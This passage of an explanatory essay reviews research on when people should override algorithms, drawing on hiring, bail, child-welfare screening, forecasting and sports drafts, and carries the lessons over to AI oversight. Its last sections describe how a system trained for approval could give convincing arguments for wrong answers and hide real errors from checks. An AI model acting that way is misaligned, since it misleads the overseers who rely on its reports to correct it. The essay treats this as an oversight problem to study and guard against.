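Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed roughly 14 and 12 per cent longer, respectively, than the reds hired ahead of them. Judging an override in a draft requires a similar comparison.

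The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. But the result was the same in groups with enough greens to fill every job. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not bring in faster workers either. The main weakness is that nobody assigned managers to overrule the test more or less often. Frequent exceptions went with worse hires, but a firm that banned exceptions might also lose the few good ones. These managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes than an academy coach has.

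### Bail judges

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

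A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

Some of those 80 were people the judge had detained, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. Academies have the same selective labels problem with the boys they reject. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because the work rota determined which judge heard a case, which made the assignment close to random.

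At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, though that case gave them almost no information about the later defendants. The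 two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could hardly have identified the better judges without checking their results.

Other work suggests that pressure affects how often judges follow an algorithm more than how well they use it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. One explanation is that releasing someone is less risky for a judge when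 the algorithm has recommended it. A general manager may likewise find a bad pick easier to defend if the club's model ranked the player first.

### Limiting how far people can adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a rule that clubs could copy. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of American high school students to forecast how well the student had done in a maths test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

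In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76 per cent chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. In that experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2 points.

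In a third experiment, participants used an assigned method in the first of two rounds, saw how far off they had been, and then chose a method for the second.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, so the results don't show that small adjustments made the model more accurate. The adjustments made people willing to use the model, and the limit kept them from making its predictions worse. Because people chose their own methods, the groups in the table may have differed in skill. But the researchers decided who was offered limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

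A club could let its staff adjust each player's projection by at most 1 win, enough to reverse a gap of up to 2 wins between two players. With ESPN's 2018 projections, this limit would have stopped Sacramento from taking Marvin Bagley over Luka Doncic, who was 4.3 wins ahead. It would have let the Clippers take Shai Gilgeous-Alexander over Michael Porter, who was 1.5 wins ahead. The limit looks good here partly because the results are known, and a club would have to set it by testing many past disagreements between its staff and the projections.

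A tight limit would also block some good overrides. DeAndre Jordan's rating was probably too low for a small adjustment to get him picked. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that larger adjustments can help when forecasters know something important that the model does not, and their participants had no such knowledge. A club could keep the limit for general impressions and allow a larger change for a fact that someone can verify, such as knee damage shown on a scan.

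### Catching a faulty score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. For some time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports to find out whether the workers had noticed the errors.

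Child welfare workers often noticed when a report's risk score was too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores and in 15 per cent of the others, so the workers' suspicions were usually well founded. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports with that requirement, and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake.

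These results look much better than the bail judges', but the workers had an easier job. They had to notice that the score did not match the family's records, which they could still open, while the judges had to predict behaviour better than a working algorithm. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who had always worked with the score would do as well. The same doubt applies to scouts who have never rated a player without first seeing his ranking.

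### People working with AI

For a club deciding whether a person or a model should make the final decision, the important comparison is between the two working together and the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

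*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds, with help from AI systems that were equally accurate on both tasks.

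| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds well enough to do the task without help seem to have known when to distrust the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were not good enough to tell its mistakes from its correct answers. When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct answer:

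accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + mistakes corrected − correct answers spoiled

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for an overseer to improve on its results. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, an overseer who corrects its one mistake but wrongly changes two correct answers lowers the number of correct answers to 98.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a rule that sent questions to people when the model seemed unsure. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, a majority vote of people 49.9 per cent, and the combined system 69.3 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so sending people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78 per cent.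 The system achieved almost none of that gain because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

The researchers then gave people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, their improvement could have been due to chance. The participants were paid online volunteers, so experts might have caught more mistakes, but newer and stronger models also make fewer.

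Telling people whether their decisions were right may help them judge when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in experiments that gave people this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results with feedback and worse results without it. The feedback result is tentative because few experiments varied feedback directly.

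### Agreements and conflicts with sport

Hiring managers who made frequent exceptions tended to make worse hires, and football clubs' large reaches similarly usually disappoint. The weaker bail judges' reaction to another defendant's arrest also resembles Morey's staff laughing at a photograph. Clubs that reacted to a few exciting March Madness games were right to do so, but those games, unlike the arrest, were evidence about the person being judged, and they were played against strong opponents.

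Findings differ on whether some people are reliably good at overriding. Angelova and colleagues found a minority of judges who were skilled at it, while Massey found no club with a lasting advantage in the draft and Morey found no scout better than the others. The findings may differ because there is more data on each judge. Each judge heard about 600 cases and overrode the algorithm about 110 times in three and a half years, while a football club makes about seven picks a year.

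The studies also conflict on whether people add anything. Scouts' ratings improved the predictions of statistical models in German youth football and in ice hockey, but people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the sports studies, a formula set the weight of the scouts' ratings, whereas in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. A person's knowledge can therefore improve a formula's predictions even when that person is bad at overruling it. The 2026 review supports this, because people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

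### What does not transfer from sport to AI oversight

A draft model gives each player a number that doesn't depend on who is checking it. Its mistakes eventually become public, and a club that makes a bad pick can release the player and choose again next year. None of this is certain with an AI system that writes, plans or acts for its users.

A system that can generate arguments for its correct answers can also generate them for its wrong ones. An argument is useful evidence only if the system is less able to produce a convincing one for a wrong answer. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time and produces a convincing argument for 95 per cent of its correct answers. A convincing argument then raises the chance that an answer is right above 70 per cent only if the system produces one for fewer than 95 per cent of its wrong answers.

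| Wrong answers that come with a convincing argument | Chance the answer is right, given a convincing argument |
|---|---|
| 30% | 88% |
| 90% | 71% |

In the second case the overseer learns almost nothing from the argument, but it may still persuade him. Unlike a formula for ranking basketball players, a system trained to win its overseers' approval could move from the first row towards the second. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's tendency to favour what they already believe as an obstacle to overseeing AI that is right most of the time. Morey saw a similar tendency in scouts, who arranged the evidence around a first impression. Overseers could write down their own answer before reading the system's, as scouts can before they talk. That is practical for a short question but not for a plan or program that would take days to produce.

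Identifying good overseers is even harder when nobody can check the result. Angelova and colleagues could identify the good judges because the court recorded who missed a hearing or was arrested. Without such records, an organisation cannot tell whether its overseers belong with the 10 per cent or the 90. It could plant errors, as the fault in Allegheny County did by accident, and count how many the overseers catch. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the system is trying to hide the real ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, splitting questions into smaller parts helped people with several kinds of task but not with detecting deception. The researchers suspect this was because the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, not whether the AI was being deceptive.

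Experiments also leave out much of what supervising an AI agent for a day involves, such as deciding what to check and when to interrupt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, notes that most controlled research uses artificial checking tasks.

The cost of a mistake changes which overrides make sense. Suppose an overseer can stop an action, a needless stop costs *c*, and a harmful action costs *H*. Stopping is the better choice when the chance of harm is above

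*c* ÷ (*c* + *H*)

If stopping a harmless action is as bad as allowing a harmful one, as is roughly true when a club chooses between two players, the overseer should stop only actions that are more likely than not to be harmful. If allowing the harmful action is 99 times as bad, he should stop anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, and nearly all of his stops can turn out to be unnecessary. Counting how often people beat an algorithm can therefore undervalue an overseer whose job is to prevent rare disasters. He still has to notice which actions are riskier than usual, unless he is willing to stop them all.

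Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as a tool that filters job applicants, be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so the date in the text now in force may have changed.

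Article 14 also expects overseers to stay aware that they may rely on a system too much. The phone-number exercise suggests that awareness alone will not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out more practical conditions. Overseers should know that they may override, train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, see how confident the system is, and face no career penalty for slowing the work down. The call workers in Allegheny County had the records they needed to question a score. The bail judges were free to override for any reason, and most of them made decisions worse by doing so.
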